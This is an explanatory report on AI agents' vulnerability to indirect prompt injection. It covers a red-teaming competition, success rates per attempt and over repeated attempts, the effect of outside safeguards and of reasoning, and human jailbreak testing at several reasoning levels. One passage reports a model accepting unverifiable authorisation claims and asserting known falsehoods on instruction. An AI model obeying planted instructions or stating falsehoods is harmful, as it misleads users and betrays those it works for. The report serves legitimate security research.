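*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a large public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. About 3% of the attempts succeeded. Every model failed sometimes, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both are capable models that can write long chains of thought, so the presence or absence of reasoning can't explain the 17-fold difference. Differences in training are a more likely cause. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, which suggests that the models share some weaknesses.

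An attacker who can try repeatedly does not need a high success rate on each attempt. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports another Gray Swan test, which used especially strong attacks. A single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, but the attacker succeeded within ten attempts 33.6% of the time and within 100 attempts 63% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the rate would be 38% within ten attempts and more than 99% within 100. The real figure for 100 attempts is much lower, probably because some situations are far harder to attack than others. Rival models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, had rates as high as 92%.

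Results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts to manipulate the model succeeded. When it operated a graphical interface with its long chain of thought switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

Anthropic's figures also show how much protection comes from safeguards outside the model, such as separate programs that look for attacks. The table combines Anthropic's published results for its Chrome browser agent with the rates VentureBeat reports for later models.

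| Model | Test | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Chrome agent | 12.0% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Chrome agent | 13.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Chrome agent | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, per attempt | 31.5% | 0.5% |

Only the first three rows are directly comparable. Opus 4.8 faced different attacks from Opus 4.5, so its 31.5% does not mean that it was easier to attack. In the same test as Opus 4.8, and also without safeguards, the older Sonnet 4.6 failed 50.7% of the time and the more advanced Mythos Preview failed 5.9% of the time.

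In the test of Opus 4.8 with safeguards on, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time when the model reasoned first and never when it did not, according to VentureBeat. This result goes against the prediction that reasoning protects browser agents, but the difference is too small to show that reasoning makes them less safe. The safeguards had a much larger effect, reducing the attack success rate by a factor of about 60.

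Attack success rates have continued to fall. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. In Gray Swan's general test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The browser result doesn't rule out a low success rate. If attacks succeeded in 2% of such scenarios, a test of this size would still have no successful attacks about 7% of the time. New kinds of attack might also do better than the ones tested.

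In OpenAI's tests of the Sol version of GPT-5.6, hidden attacks succeeded more often than direct ones. The company's own attacking model succeeded about 0.05% of the time when it addressed Sol directly in chat. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), instructions hidden in outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against the Terra version and 2.94% against the Luna version. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be completely solved.

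### Capability and robustness

More capable models are often, but not reliably, more robust. On Anthropic's browser test, the small Haiku 4.5 did slightly better than the larger Sonnet 4.5 without safeguards, and the still larger Opus 4.5 did better than both. Zaremba and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger models were modestly more robust on most tasks. They also cite a study in which models trained with more computation were worse at resisting attempts to get around their safety rules.

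A model that resists one kind of manipulation may still be open to another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on an outside test of prompt injection, in which instructions are planted in material the model reads, such as web pages. But Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. It was also more willing than other recent Claude models to assert things it knew to be false when instructed to, if it judged the harm to be low.

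### What the prediction gets right and wrong

The prediction is correct for an important class of attacks, those in which the model has a clear rule and enough information to apply it. Longer reasoning often makes these attacks fail, even if nobody trained the model against them. Unlike adversarial training, longer reasoning needs no examples of attacks, and it usually also improves ordinary answers.

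Reasoning can help a model resist manipulation, but it is not the main thing that determines how easily someone can manipulate the model. A model can use a chain of thought to compare a stray instruction with what the user asked for, which gives it a check that does not depend on the attacker's text. Reasoning can't make a vague rule precise or confirm that a stranger is a doctor, and the model may not notice an influence such as flattery. In those cases it needs better rules, better information or an outside safeguard, because reasoning for longer about the attacker's own material may not correct the error.

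Reasoning also seems to protect models better against fixed attacks than against people who adapt. Zaremba and colleagues had forty people try to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The testers collected 20 successful attacks at every level, but the average number of attempts per success rose from 11.0 at the lowest level to about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. When the researchers reused each attack at the other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.
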